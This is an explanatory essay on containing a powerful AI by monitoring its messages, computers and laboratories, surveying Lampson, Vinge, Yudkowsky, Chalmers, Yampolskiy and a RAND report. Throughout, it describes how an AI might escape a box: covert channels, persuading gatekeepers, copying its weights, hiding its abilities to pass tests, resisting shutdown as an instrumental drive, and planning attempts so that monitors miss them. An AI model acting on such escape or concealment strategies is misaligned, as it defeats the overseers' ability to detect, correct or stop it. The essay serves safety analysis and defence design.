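# Containing a powerful AI by monitoring its communications, computers and laboratories

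## What it means to contain an AI by monitoring

AI containment is any measure that limits an AI's effect on the world without relying on the AI's own goals being good. Other work on AI safety tries to make an AI want the right things. Containment is for cases where that work fails, or where nobody can tell whether it succeeded. Suppose a company or government builds a powerful AI with goals that nobody wanted. Could people still keep it harmless by watching the messages it sends, the computers it could run on and the laboratories it might use? The question is hardest for a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, and writers have disagreed about the answer for more than thirty years.

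### Messages, computers and laboratories

An AI is a program, and a program changes nothing in the world except through the people and machines that respond to its output.

Sending messages takes the least equipment. An AI that can only output text can still advise, bargain, flatter or lie, and a reader who believes it can then do anything a human can do on its behalf. The gatekeeper, the person who reads a contained AI's messages or can grant it more access, is therefore part of the containment, and possibly its weakest part. Messages to machines also count, and a human may never read a command sent to a server or an order placed with an online supplier.

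Computers matter because an AI needs them to run and can move between them. Anyone with enough hardware and a copy of a trained model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can run the same AI somewhere else. Once a second copy is running, switching off the first achieves little. Extra hardware may also make an AI more capable. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) lists a growing supply of hardware among the routes by which a self-improving AI could become superintelligent.

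An AI might design a virus or a machine entirely in software, but a person or robot in a laboratory or factory still has to grow or build it. Physical tests also take time, no matter how intelligent whoever plans them is.

A gap in one of these channels tends to open the others, since a person whom an AI has persuaded can rent a server or order laboratory supplies. But an AI that gets a message past its gatekeeper gains little if the owner of the rented server notices the unusual load and the supplier refuses the order. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, start from a similar premise, that a loss of control requires not only capability but also resources, permissions and affordances (the actions that an AI's tools and connections make possible).

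### The box and the world outside it

Some of the monitoring takes place inside the AI's box and some outside it. The box consists of the isolated computer, software and staff procedures used to contain the AI. Its best-known feature is the air gap, which means that the computer has no network link to the outside world. External supervision is the monitoring of networks, computers and laboratories outside the box, so that an AI that gets out still cannot act freely.

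Barrett and Baum made a similar distinction with slightly different boundaries. They define containment as any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", which is enough power to dominate the world. Containment is confinement when the restriction is part of the AI system itself, including its software, hardware and attachments such as cameras, screens and robot arms. A metal case that blocks the computer's radio emissions counts as confinement, even though people have to install it. Containment is enforcement when one or more AIs stop another AI from gaining the advantage. Human inspectors at a data centre are neither confinement nor enforcement. They belong to a further type of containment, measures by the rest of society, which Barrett and Baum mention in a footnote but leave out of their model. External supervision covers most of these measures, and also covers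 enforcement when AIs do the monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a current example. It proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while leaving today's safe applications in use.

The model itself shows why containment attracts people who doubt that anyone can give an AI safe goals. It is a fault tree, a diagram with which engineers trace the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. Six conditions must all hold before the catastrophe at the top occurs:

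- a self-improving AI can in principle reach superintelligence;
- somebody builds such an AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make its goals safe fail;
- the AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

The catastrophe requires all six, so successful containment is enough to prevent it, whatever the AI wants. However, the model doesn't include probabilities, and containment must work for as long as the AI exists.

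Another branch of the same tree is easy to overlook in the debate about boxes: containment of a superintelligence can also fail because nobody tried it. Barrett and Baum write that developers may lack the means to contain their AI, may think containment useless, or may want the AI to gain the advantage. External supervision might still help when developers build no box, since an inspector of large computers or a supplier of DNA can make checks without knowing whose AI is involved.

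### Where the idea comes from

The problem of containing a program predates any AI powerful enough to need containing. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson described a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. He called constraining such a program the confinement problem. The customer can detect poor work from wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no evidence.

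Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a program to leak information and sorted them into three kinds. The program might write to storage that an outsider can later read. It might misuse a legitimate channel, for example by encoding data in the bill that the owner receives for the service. Or it might use a covert channel, which is something not meant to carry messages, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. Someone who watches the machine speed up and slow down can read a message from the pattern. With suitable coding, any effect, however faint, is enough to carry the message.

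Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would stop all of this, but Lampson judged that rule "quite impractical", because even reading a file or waiting for a turn on the processor involves the operating system. The alternative was to list every channel and block each one, but Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. For covert channels, Lampson's note ends with an easier option, which is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Later designers of boxes for AI inherited that compromise. Their problem is harder than Lampson's in one respect, because a contained AI may be far cleverer than the people who wrote it. It is easier in another, because the AI has to find or create an accomplice outside, while Lampson's program already had one who knew what to look for.

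Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, brought confinement into the discussion of superhuman machines twenty years later. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could use such machines safely by restricting them with rules or physical barriers and examining their results. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, answered that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited communication with masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, the prisoner could do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that over some years of such thinking the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to the prisoner's release.

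The story depends on the masters listening to the prisoner's advice. Masters who ignored everything the prisoner said would be much safer, but they would have no reason to keep a prisoner. The story does not show that fast thinking can make up for poor information. A prisoner who knows little about the house next door could reason for a century and still guess wrong about it. Vinge made a second argument, against rules built into the machine's mind, that applies equally to physical boxes. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals.

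In *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016), the practical worry is testing. Developers of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as able as a human across most kinds of thinking, will want to test it before they trust it. If it is capable enough, the test itself may be dangerous. The paper illustrates this with an AI that learns to play a video game and whose only goal is a high score. The AI finds that exploiting faults in the game earns more points than playing well, and it pushes the score to the largest number the game can store. It then finds a fault in the surrounding software that allows a larger number still. It never aims to escape, but it treats every fault as another feature of its world and ends up running freely on a server. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that real AI agents had got out of test environments.

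Babcock and colleagues set six requirements for a container in which developers could run such tests:

- It blocks every unintended way in or out, including radio interference, remnants of deleted files and anything that the AI could store from one test to the next.
- It keeps logs and debugging data out of the AI's control, so that what a programmer sees is the computation that took place and not a display that the AI has chosen.
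- It supports tripwires, automatic checks that shut the AI down when it behaves wrongly, and the AI can neither remove them nor study them in detail.
- It makes runs repeatable: the same inputs give the same result, so that developers can reproduce odd behaviour and examine it.
- It lets the developers restore the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- It prevents separate tests on the same hardware from communicating with each other.

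An air gap helps with the first of these six requirements but does almost nothing for the other five. Half of the requirements concern what the keepers can know rather than where the AI can go, and keepers can't monitor an AI if the logs they read are falsified. In 2016 no available software met all six. Babcock and colleagues thought developers could build a container that did, mostly from existing parts. The developers would stack several dissimilar barriers and add alarms, so that an AI that broke through one barrier would set off an alarm before it got through the next.

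Containment measures differ in how much they burden the developer and limit the AI. A measure is called light if it is no more of a burden to a developer than an ordinary software library, medium if it noticeably slows the AI or the work on it, and heavy if it severely reduces the AI's usefulness. Restricting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers would be heavy, because it would largely prevent the AI from talking its way out but would also prevent it from explaining anything. Vinge's point about competition applies here, because a developer in a race has a reason to choose the lightest measure that looks credible.

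### Why an AI might resist

Containment has to work against an AI that may pursue a goal its keepers oppose and keep looking for a way around each barrier. If it only had to withstand accidents, it would be a fairly ordinary piece of engineering.

An AI can have such determination without anyone programming it in. An AI whose only goal is to prove as many theorems as it can has a reason to stay on, because it can't prove any once its keepers switch it off. It also has a reason to get more computers, because it could prove more theorems with more computing power. Both reasons would still apply if its goal were to win at chess or make a profit. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes a prominent theory of "basic AI drives", which holds that an advanced AI with almost any goal will tend to seek self-preservation, self-improvement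 and resources as means to that goal. A barrier between the AI and those things is therefore an obstacle to its goal.

The argument that an AI would resist does not depend on a survival instinct, which natural selection gave to animals but not to AIs. It requires only that the AI has a goal reaching some way into the future, understands its own situation and plans well. An AI that lacks one of these, for instance because it cares only about finishing its current short task, might never resist. Babcock and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the reasoning holds for a wide range of designs but certainly not all. In their 2017 guidelines, they add that even if the theory is false, it still gives an upper bound on the difficulty, which is reason enough for someone designing a box to plan for an AI determined to resist.

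Good behaviour in the box is weaker evidence of safety when the AI is determined to get out. Babcock and colleagues point out that an AI that knows its developers are testing it will probably want to pass, even when the test is for a quality it does not have. Rare flaws in the containment also matter more, because an accident would seldom hit one, whereas a determined AI searches for it and needs to find it only once. But the keepers may notice the search. If every failed attempt risks an alarm and a shutdown, the AI cannot try everything, and much of the disagreement about containment is about how large that risk would be for an AI much cleverer than the people watching.

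### When the AI is a later one

From Vinge onwards, most discussion has been about the first dangerous AI in a world that has made no preparations. An AI built after the first powerful systems might instead face existing monitoring that earlier AIs help to run. The programmer Vitalik Buterin made this point in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which a single AI system gains overwhelming power within a few years. He objected that the leading AI in the scenario improves very fast while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they were.

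Earlier AIs could help by doing routine security work. Many good security practices fail because they take too much labour, or because someone would have to monitor the people doing the monitoring. Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* argues that cheap AI labour would make such practices feasible. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a race between a feedback loop in which AIs speed up the development of more capable AIs and another in which people use AIs safely to strengthen the defences that keep the first loop in check. He expects AI to make society much more competent in general, at least if it has time to change the economy before superintelligence arrives, which it may not.

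The AIs that do the enforcing must also be both able and motivated to stop the others, as Barrett and Baum had argued. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a reply to Buterin on the forum LessWrong, points out that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition, and those same AIs would be designing the defences. They could fail to deliver the part that mattered, or deliver a poor version of it. So a later AI is easier to contain only if its predecessors were trustworthy, or if people could check their work. People also have to build the monitoring, and RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a page from the American research institute's centre on advanced AI, reports as a common finding that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it comes.

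### Three answers

Some people think no containment can hold against a superintelligence, because it will find a flaw in the box or persuade someone to open it. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Bloom and Multicore also judge that long-term boxing is unlikely to work. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, instead hypothesize that limits of computation, information and physics bind every agent, however intelligent, and that safeguards based on those limits, though imperfect, could deny, delay and expose its actions. Others think containment can only buy time. Babcock and colleagues take this position in their 2017 guidelines, which treat the container as a tool for testing AIs until researchers can build ones that do not need it.

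## The view that no containment holds against a superintelligence

The case against containment usually has three steps. Designers can close only the escape routes they can imagine. A superintelligence can search a larger set of routes, including some its keepers would not recognise even if they saw them. And one escape may be enough, because people may be unable to reverse it. The best-known defenders of this case are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, the philosopher David Chalmers, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who also co-wrote the two containment papers by Babcock and colleagues. They make this claim only about an AI that is far beyond human ability, wants to escape, and is kept by people who want to use it.

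### A message from the stars

Vinge's prisoner thought a million times faster than its masters. In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the prisoner is all of humanity, although the characters do not know it at first.

In the story, the average IQ is 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one star each second, timed so that the sequence looks regular only from Earth. Each change makes a star either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so it carries one bit. The sequence soon proves highly repetitive, in a pattern that suggests rows of 512 cells with 32 bits in each cell. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when 256 rows have arrived, a little over four million bits.

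Scientists study this grid for ten years and are left with two explanations. The grid may be a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, much as a photograph shows a three-dimensional scene in two dimensions. Or it may encode a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to fixed rules. Then a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the picture explanation, because they fit objects that have moved slightly. The third grid shows how the movement is changing and leads to a major revision of the theory. The fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected. By then they have worked out much of the physics of another universe from a few frames of a film.

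The senders in Yudkowsky's story turn out to be slow and rather dim beings who seem to be running our universe as a simulation on their computer. People decide to hide how much they understand. After a million years they learn how to signal back. They persuade the senders to give them internet access and eventually gain control over matter in the senders' world, without the senders ever suspecting anything. Between the senders' first words and the takeover, half a billion years pass inside the simulation and three days pass outside it, a ratio of about 60 billion to one.

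Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from data, since each additional bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. But twenty perfectly informative bits would be enough to pick one explanation out of a million equally likely ones, and the first grid alone has four million bits. He compares taking comfort in this limit to putting on a flame-retardant suit against a supernova because its power is finite. His boldest claim is that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would be considering Einstein's general theory of relativity by the third frame, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis".

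All this assumes that the data contain traces of whatever the observer needs to know. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that a film of a falling apple does not contain them. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. The film would show apples falling side by side, with no sign that they attract each other. To guess the right law, the AI would have to suppose that there was a vastly heavier object out of view. Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment to detect the attraction between two balls, including a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out draughts. The post opens with pictures of an apple and some grass, which titotal later reveals are computer graphics made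 by software that contains no law of gravitation, so an AI that deduced relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

Some readers replied that relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory when both are written out from first principles, so a superintelligence would have no reason to favor Newton's. This supports Yudkowsky's literal claim, which was only that the AI would consider relativity. But an AI that has to act must also know which of countless theories to rely on, and the reply does less to show that it could.

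The apple example matters less for containment than it seems because, as titotal concedes, no real AI would have so little information. A model trained on human writing starts out with a great deal of information about people and computers. Even Yudkowsky's prisoners rely on more than inference to escape. They talk to the senders for what feels to them like millions of years, and they read the senders' physics papers. They get out because they have far more time than the senders, they hide their ability, and the senders give them a network connection without monitoring what they do with it. If the senders had been more careful, the same intelligence might have achieved much less.

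### A box that leaks nothing

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considered more careful keepers and asked how secure a box could be in principle. The singularity is a runaway process in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. In a "leakproof" singularity, this process would run entirely inside a simulated world whose laws prevent anything done there from affecting the world outside. People would observe the AIs and release them only if they proved harmless. According to a blog report of a talk he gave the year before, *The leakproof singularity* (2009), Chalmers recommended a simulated world as the safest route to superintelligence.

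In the published paper he concludes that a truly leakproof world is "impossible, or at least pointless". If nothing gets out, nobody can learn anything from the AI, and observing it at all lets information into our world. The observers can also let the AI out, and they will have reasons to, since many of its benefits may depend on giving it more access. If the AI can talk to them, it can describe the diseases it would cure. Forbidding conversation would not be enough if the AI had read human texts, because it could use them to learn how people think, and then act within its own world in a way that would make observers release it.

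So the keepers must also stop information from leaking in. Chalmers argues that no amount of care can prevent this completely, because somebody has to design the simulated world and the design may contain clues about the designer. A superintelligence might notice these clues, or it might act on the mere possibility that designers exist. He concludes that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will".

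This conclusion goes further than the argument for it. Chalmers is confident that a superintelligence would escape if it talks to people or has read about them. If it has done neither, he writes only that it "might" find clues and "might" devise a way out. The conclusion also depends partly on his definition of a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He is much more hopeful about AIs nearer to human ability. He expects an initial period in which people could observe them without giving them control, and he thinks keeping them in a virtual world is almost certainly safer than giving them robot bodies.

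Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make a similar point about usefulness without relying on psychology. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call an AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete "safe, but useless". They then imagine an AI that may talk to one person, Alice, who hopes to get a miraculous new technology from it. To build something no human could have invented, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can act in the world through her. It doesn't need to trick her into opening the box, although Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently clever AI could do that too, and he once talked his way out when he played the AI in a role-play game.

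The argument is strong for inventions and weaker for answers that Alice can check without trusting the AI. If she asks for the factors of a large number, she can check them by multiplying them herself. It is hard to say how much of a superintelligence's value lies in such answers, but the cure for cancer that people hope to get from one is much closer to an invention.

Yudkowsky and Soares now consider the debate somewhat quaint, because AI companies connect their models to the internet, let them run code and give them access to people's email. Like Vinge, they expect competition to favour the less restricted AI. That is a reason to doubt that anyone will use containment, whether or not it would work.

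### What Yampolskiy claims

Yampolskiy has spent more time than the others on how a box might be built. His first reply to Chalmers, *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), proposed a confinement protocol that "might delay" the harm while people benefited from the AI. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes his protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

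Yampolskiy makes his broadest case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey of reasons to think that nobody can fully control an advanced AI. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Cryptographers also plan for the worst case, because a defence that survives it will survive the others. He adds that people may get several tries at the easier problems but only one at controlling such a superintelligence. When the possible loss is the human species, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He describes limits on what an AI can do as temporary measures at best.

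The survey also contains a short proof that perfect control is impossible. If an AI is given the order "Disobey!", obeying the order means disobeying it, and if the AI disobeys, it is also out of control. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) pointed out in *Impossibility Results in AI* that the proof covers every sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even a person's control over himself. The proof therefore cannot explain why a superintelligence would be harder to contain than a human.

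Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists "uncontainability" as a separate result: if a superintelligence chooses to harm people, nobody can prevent it by recognising the intention in advance. The result depends on a theorem about what computers can decide, which Alfonseca and colleagues also use in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that such results rule out 100% guarantees. That leaves open whether a given box would fail once in ten years or once in ten million, which is most of what someone deciding whether to build it needs to know.

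Yampolskiy would answer that even a small risk of extinction is too large if the keepers get no second chance. They might not get one because an escaped AI could copy itself everywhere, according to The Spectator's account of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The chance that a box ever fails during its lifetime therefore matters more than the chance that it fails on any particular day.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

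Suppose each attempt to escape a box has a one in a thousand chance of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that the first 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the AI has about a 63% chance of escaping. After about 4,600 attempts, that chance rises to 99%. A better box only increases the number of attempts needed. CS 161's *Security Principles*, a chapter of a university textbook on computer security, tells students to assume that if an attack works one time in a million, the attacker will try it a million times, which again gives about a 63% chance of success.

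But this treats failure as free. Suppose instead that after each failed attempt the keepers have a 50% chance of noticing and shutting the AI down for good. The AI then succeeds at its first attempt with a probability of 0.001. It gets a second attempt only if the first fails and nobody notices, which has a probability of 0.999 × 0.5, or just under a half. Its chance of reaching a third is just under a quarter, and so on. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the keepers catch each failure with probability *d*, the chance that the AI ever escapes is

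*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

With these numbers it is about 0.2%, even if the AI would otherwise have kept trying forever, because the AI gets only about two attempts on average.

Detection doesn't have to be nearly that good to make a difference. With the same one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt, the results are:

| Chance of catching each failed attempt | Chance of escape within 1,000 attempts |
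|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 43% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |

The dispute is therefore about detection and what the keepers do afterwards. If they catch the AI and restart it in the same unrepaired box 1,000 times, a risk of only 0.2% per run becomes about 86% over all the runs. The textbook calls detection without response pointless, and in this example it almost is.

People who expect containment to fail can also challenge the one-in-a-thousand chance that an attempt succeeds. A clever AI can plan its escape in thought, where a mistake sets off no alarm, and act only when it has a good chance. If that chance is one in two, the AI escapes with a probability of 67%, even though the keepers would catch half of its failures. The prisoners in Yudkowsky's story are similarly careful. They decide not to probe the simulation for bugs, in case they accidentally shut themselves down,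 and they plan for ages before they act. Some attempts may also look like ordinary behaviour. CS 161 advises defenders to assume that an attacker can interact with a system without anyone noticing.

The assumption of independence can mislead in the other direction, by overstating the risk. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the box has a flaw, the total risk cannot exceed 0.1% however often the AI tries. The figure of 63% applies only if each attempt has its own independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, as if somebody rebuilt the box each time or the AI kept thinking of something new.

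### Does every box have a fatal flaw?

That makes the existence of flaws the most important premise in the case against containment, and ordinary software offers considerable evidence for it. Code normally has one to five defects per thousand lines, according to CS 161, so a program of 100,000 lines would have 100 to 500. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue, Yudkowsky describes a program that accepts a kilobyte of input, which allows about 10<sup>2400</sup> different inputs, and supposes that 10<sup>100</sup> of them make it misbehave. A computer that tried a billion random inputs a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but an intelligent adversary who understands the program might find one quickly. Years of use without a failure are therefore poor evidence that a box will hold an AI that is looking for a way out.

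Adding barriers can help less than it appears to. The same dialogue describes a programmer who hides seven keys in seven parts of a computer. An intruder who finds a way to read the whole disk gets all seven at once. Babcock and colleagues wanted a container's barriers to be dissimilar. That is the right response, but someone still has to judge whether barriers that look different share a weakness.

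*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's paper, points out that Stuxnet, a malicious program, got across an air gap. It argues that nobody should expect safeguards that humans have already beaten to stop a superintelligence. The warning is fair, but the people behind Stuxnet were outside the isolated computers and could gather information, test their work and recruit help. A contained AI has to start from the inside, with only the resources its keepers have left it.

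The security expert in Yudkowsky's dialogue likewise says that if a system really has no way of misbehaving, it does not matter whether the attacker has the higher IQ, because "it's not an arm-wrestling contest". Because of the error rates, CS 161 recommends keeping the part of a system that security depends on as small as possible. At the usual rate, 1,000 lines of code contain one to five defects, few enough that people could hope to find them all. A defect also matters only if the AI can reach it and gain something useful by exploiting it. The premise is therefore plausible for complicated boxes but much less plausible for very simple ones.

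The reply is that any real box is more complicated than its design. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a human who also plays perfectly, so within the game that human can contain any intelligence. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a computer playing the game is also a physical object in a complicated world. If it could turn its circuits into a radio, it could act outside the game.

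*Strong uncontainability*, a companion entry, describes what such unexpected moves might be like. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use strategies that people would not recognise as promising even after reading them in full. For example, somebody from the tenth century who was asked how people would cool their houses a thousand years later might suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but would not suggest an air conditioner. Even with the exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because it depends on facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that nobody then knew. People monitoring a strongly uncontainable agent could likewise read all its plans and approve a dangerous one.

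How far this example applies to other fields depends on how much remains to be discovered in them. Much probably remains to be discovered about human psychology, so a new method of persuasion would not be very surprising. The rules of chemistry are well known, and the entry accepts that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. An AI without a rich way to communicate would have to escape through something unexpected in physics or in the computer itself. The entry asks how confident people could reasonably be, under the best conditions, that such an AI is contained, and whether the figure is closer to 20% or 80%, but it gives no answer. Even 80% would be far too low to stake the human species on, though it would also mean that escape is far from certain.

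### Prisons

A common objection to this view is that people routinely confine intelligent agents. Prisons usually hold their prisoners, even though the prisoners often outnumber the guards and may be more intelligent than them. Many of the barriers are walls, which have no intelligence.

Defenders of the impossibility view answer that guards and prisoners are close in ability. Even the cleverest prisoner and the dullest guard have the same kind of brain, think and act at the same speed and know roughly the same facts, so the guard can guess most of what the prisoner might try. A guard whose intelligence compared to the prisoner's as a mouse's does to a human's could not guess this. Everitt and Hutter, researchers quoted by Yampolskiy, think that controlling an AI bent on escape "may be nearly impossible if the difference in intelligence is large".

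This answer works well for guards but less well for walls. A great physicist in a bare concrete cell is no closer to escaping than anyone else, because knowing how to make a drill does not provide one. The difference in ability matters earlier, when the builders decide what the wall has to withstand. If they are like medieval knights preparing for an enemy with nuclear weapons, a comparison from the commentary on Vermeer and Heitzenrater, careful control of swords and horses will not save them. According to the same commentary, however, a gap of that size is far from guaranteed.

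Prison builders have learned from centuries of escapes, but the first people to contain a superintelligence will have no earlier escape by one to study. They could practise on weaker AIs, though this would help only if the superintelligence behaved in a similar way. They could also use machines as guards, which would narrow the gap in speed, and perhaps in intelligence, between the guards and the superintelligence.

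Two other differences between imprisoning a person and containing an AI favour the pessimists, and neither depends on how intelligent the AI is. A prison can restrict what its inmates send out without defeating its purpose, because it does not need them to invent anything, as an AI's developers may need the AI to do. An occasional escape from prison is also tolerable, since a fugitive is in only one place and the police can keep looking, whereas an AI that had copied itself to a thousand computers would still be free after they had found 999 of them.

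## The view that physical and informational limits bind any agent

Some people who think containment can work hope to find more barriers that, like a prison wall, hold even if the prisoner is cleverer than the guards, because their strength comes from physics or mathematics. They accept that a superintelligence would outthink its keepers, but they claim that some tasks are impossible or slow for any mind, and that people can arrange things so that an AI has to perform one of these tasks before it can do serious harm.

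Vermeer and Heitzenrater claimed in a 2025 RAND report that physical and informational limits bind any agent. They are concerned less with containing an AI than with protecting the outside world, especially with how critical infrastructure could withstand an AI that is already attacking it. Such defences, if they worked, would also help against an AI that obeys a malicious owner.

### A superintelligence as a security problem

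Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe safeguards with four concepts that security engineers already use. A primitive is a basic building block whose behaviour depends on physics or mathematics, such as a cipher or a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. A protocol sets out how people and machines use the primitives together, for example which two officials must both approve a command. Practices keep the protocol workable when staff forget passwords or go on holiday. A threat model specifies what the attacker can do.

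To judge whether a lock is secure, an engineer needs a more specific description of the attacker than "something far cleverer than us". The description might be of an attacker who reads every message on the network, has a billion times today's computing power and cannot enter the building. If the attacker later recruits a cleaner, the engineer knows which assumption has failed and which defences relied on it. However, a threat model does not protect against strategies that nobody thought to include, and these are the ones that worry Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy.

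The primitives are supposed to be strong because there are limits on computation, information and the manipulation of matter. Some calculations need more steps than any computer could carry out. No one can learn a fact from data that contain no trace of it. Making or moving anything takes time, energy and materials.

In general, though, the limits on intelligence are far off. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, and possibly millions or billions of times faster. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could multiply effective compute (computing power adjusted for how well software uses it) by about a trillion, and that better chips could multiply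 it by another million, for a combined factor of 10<sup>18</sup>.

So the limits of physics offer little comfort unless one of them stops the AI from doing a particular thing. Guessing a secret key is a clear example of an act that such a limit can prevent. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 60 extra bits multiply it by about 10<sup>18</sup>. Even if an AI gained 10<sup>18</sup> times more computing power and used all of it to guess keys, its keepers could cancel the gain by making the key 60 bits longer, which is about eight characters of text.

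Energy sets a limit too. At room temperature, an ordinary computer must use at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules to erase one bit. Counting through all the values of a 256-bit key would therefore take more than a trillion times the energy that the sun will give off in its lifetime. A quantum computer could search the keys in about the square root of that many steps, which is still more than 10<sup>38</sup>. These figures apply only to searching through the keys, which may be unnecessary for an attacker who finds a flaw in the cipher.

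### Alice, Bob and AIvan

The RAND report illustrates its approach with a simplified story in which Alice wants to send Bob a message and an AI called AIvan wants to read it. As Vermeer and Heitzenrater raise AIvan's assumed abilities, Alice and Bob add controls.

At first AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline. Their equipment can still leak information through radio waves, so they put it inside a Faraday cage, a conductive enclosure that blocks those waves. Because AIvan might also attack the cipher itself, they adopt post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Finally, AIvan may be able to invent new physics, and Alice and Bob fall back on a one-time pad, a cipher with a truly random key as long as the message.

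Each control inconveniences Alice and Bob, since somebody has to carry the offline keys and the one-time pad eventually runs out. But AIvan can no longer do everything unnoticed in software. It may have to get equipment close to the building or find a human helper, either of which could attract attention.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater write that perfect containment may never exist, and hope for safeguards that "deny, delay, and expose" what a superintelligence does. Some attacks would be impossible, others would require AIvan to use more time, computing power or energy, and many would run a greater risk of discovery. They call this a hypothesis and leave testing it to others.

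### Why intelligence does not help against a one-time pad

In at least one case, encryption can hide a message's contents completely. Without the key, no attacker can learn anything from a message encrypted with a one-time pad except its length and when it was sent.

Suppose Alice and Bob have numbered 16 possible orders from 0000 to 1111, and Alice wants to send order 1011. They already share a secret key, 0110, which they made by tossing a coin for each bit. Alice compares the message with the key one bit at a time, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they agree. She sends the result, 1101. Bob compares 1101 with the key in the same way and gets 1011.

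AIvan intercepts 1101 and considers what the order might be. For every possible order, exactly one key would have produced what it intercepted. Five of the 16 cases are:

| If the order was | the key must have been |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 1101 |
| 0001 | 1100 |
| 1010 | 0111 |
| 1011 | 0110 |
| 1111 | 0010 |

The coin tosses made all 16 keys equally likely, so AIvan has no reason to prefer one row to another. Whatever the order was, the chance that Alice would send 1101 was 1/16. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives

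P(order | 1101) = P(order) × (1/16) / (1/16) = P(order).

If AIvan thought there was a 70% chance that the order was 1011 before it intercepted the bits, it still thinks so afterwards. Anything it knew about Alice's habits remains useful. A faster computer would only let AIvan write out the 16 rows sooner. Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence could extract far more from each bit of evidence than Einstein did does not apply here, because the intercepted bits contain no evidence about the order.

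The proof depends on the key being random, secret and never used twice. Suppose Alice uses the key 0110 again to send the order 0010, which becomes 0100. AIvan can compare the two intercepted messages, 1101 and 0100, and find that they differ in the first and last bits. The two orders differ in the same places, so AIvan has learned where they differ without knowing the key. If it discovers one order, it can work out the other.

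The pad does not prevent tampering either. If AIvan changes the last bit on the way, Bob receives 1100 and decodes it as 1010, which is the wrong order. But random codes can make successful forgery very unlikely. Alice and Bob could share two random 20-bit strings, one meaning "open the door" and the other "keep it shut". An AI that has seen the string for "keep it shut" would still have only about a one in a million chance of guessing the other, and Bob could treat any wrong guess as an attack. This is the favourable case from the arithmetic of repeated attempts, because an attempt is likely to fail and the failure is easy to notice.

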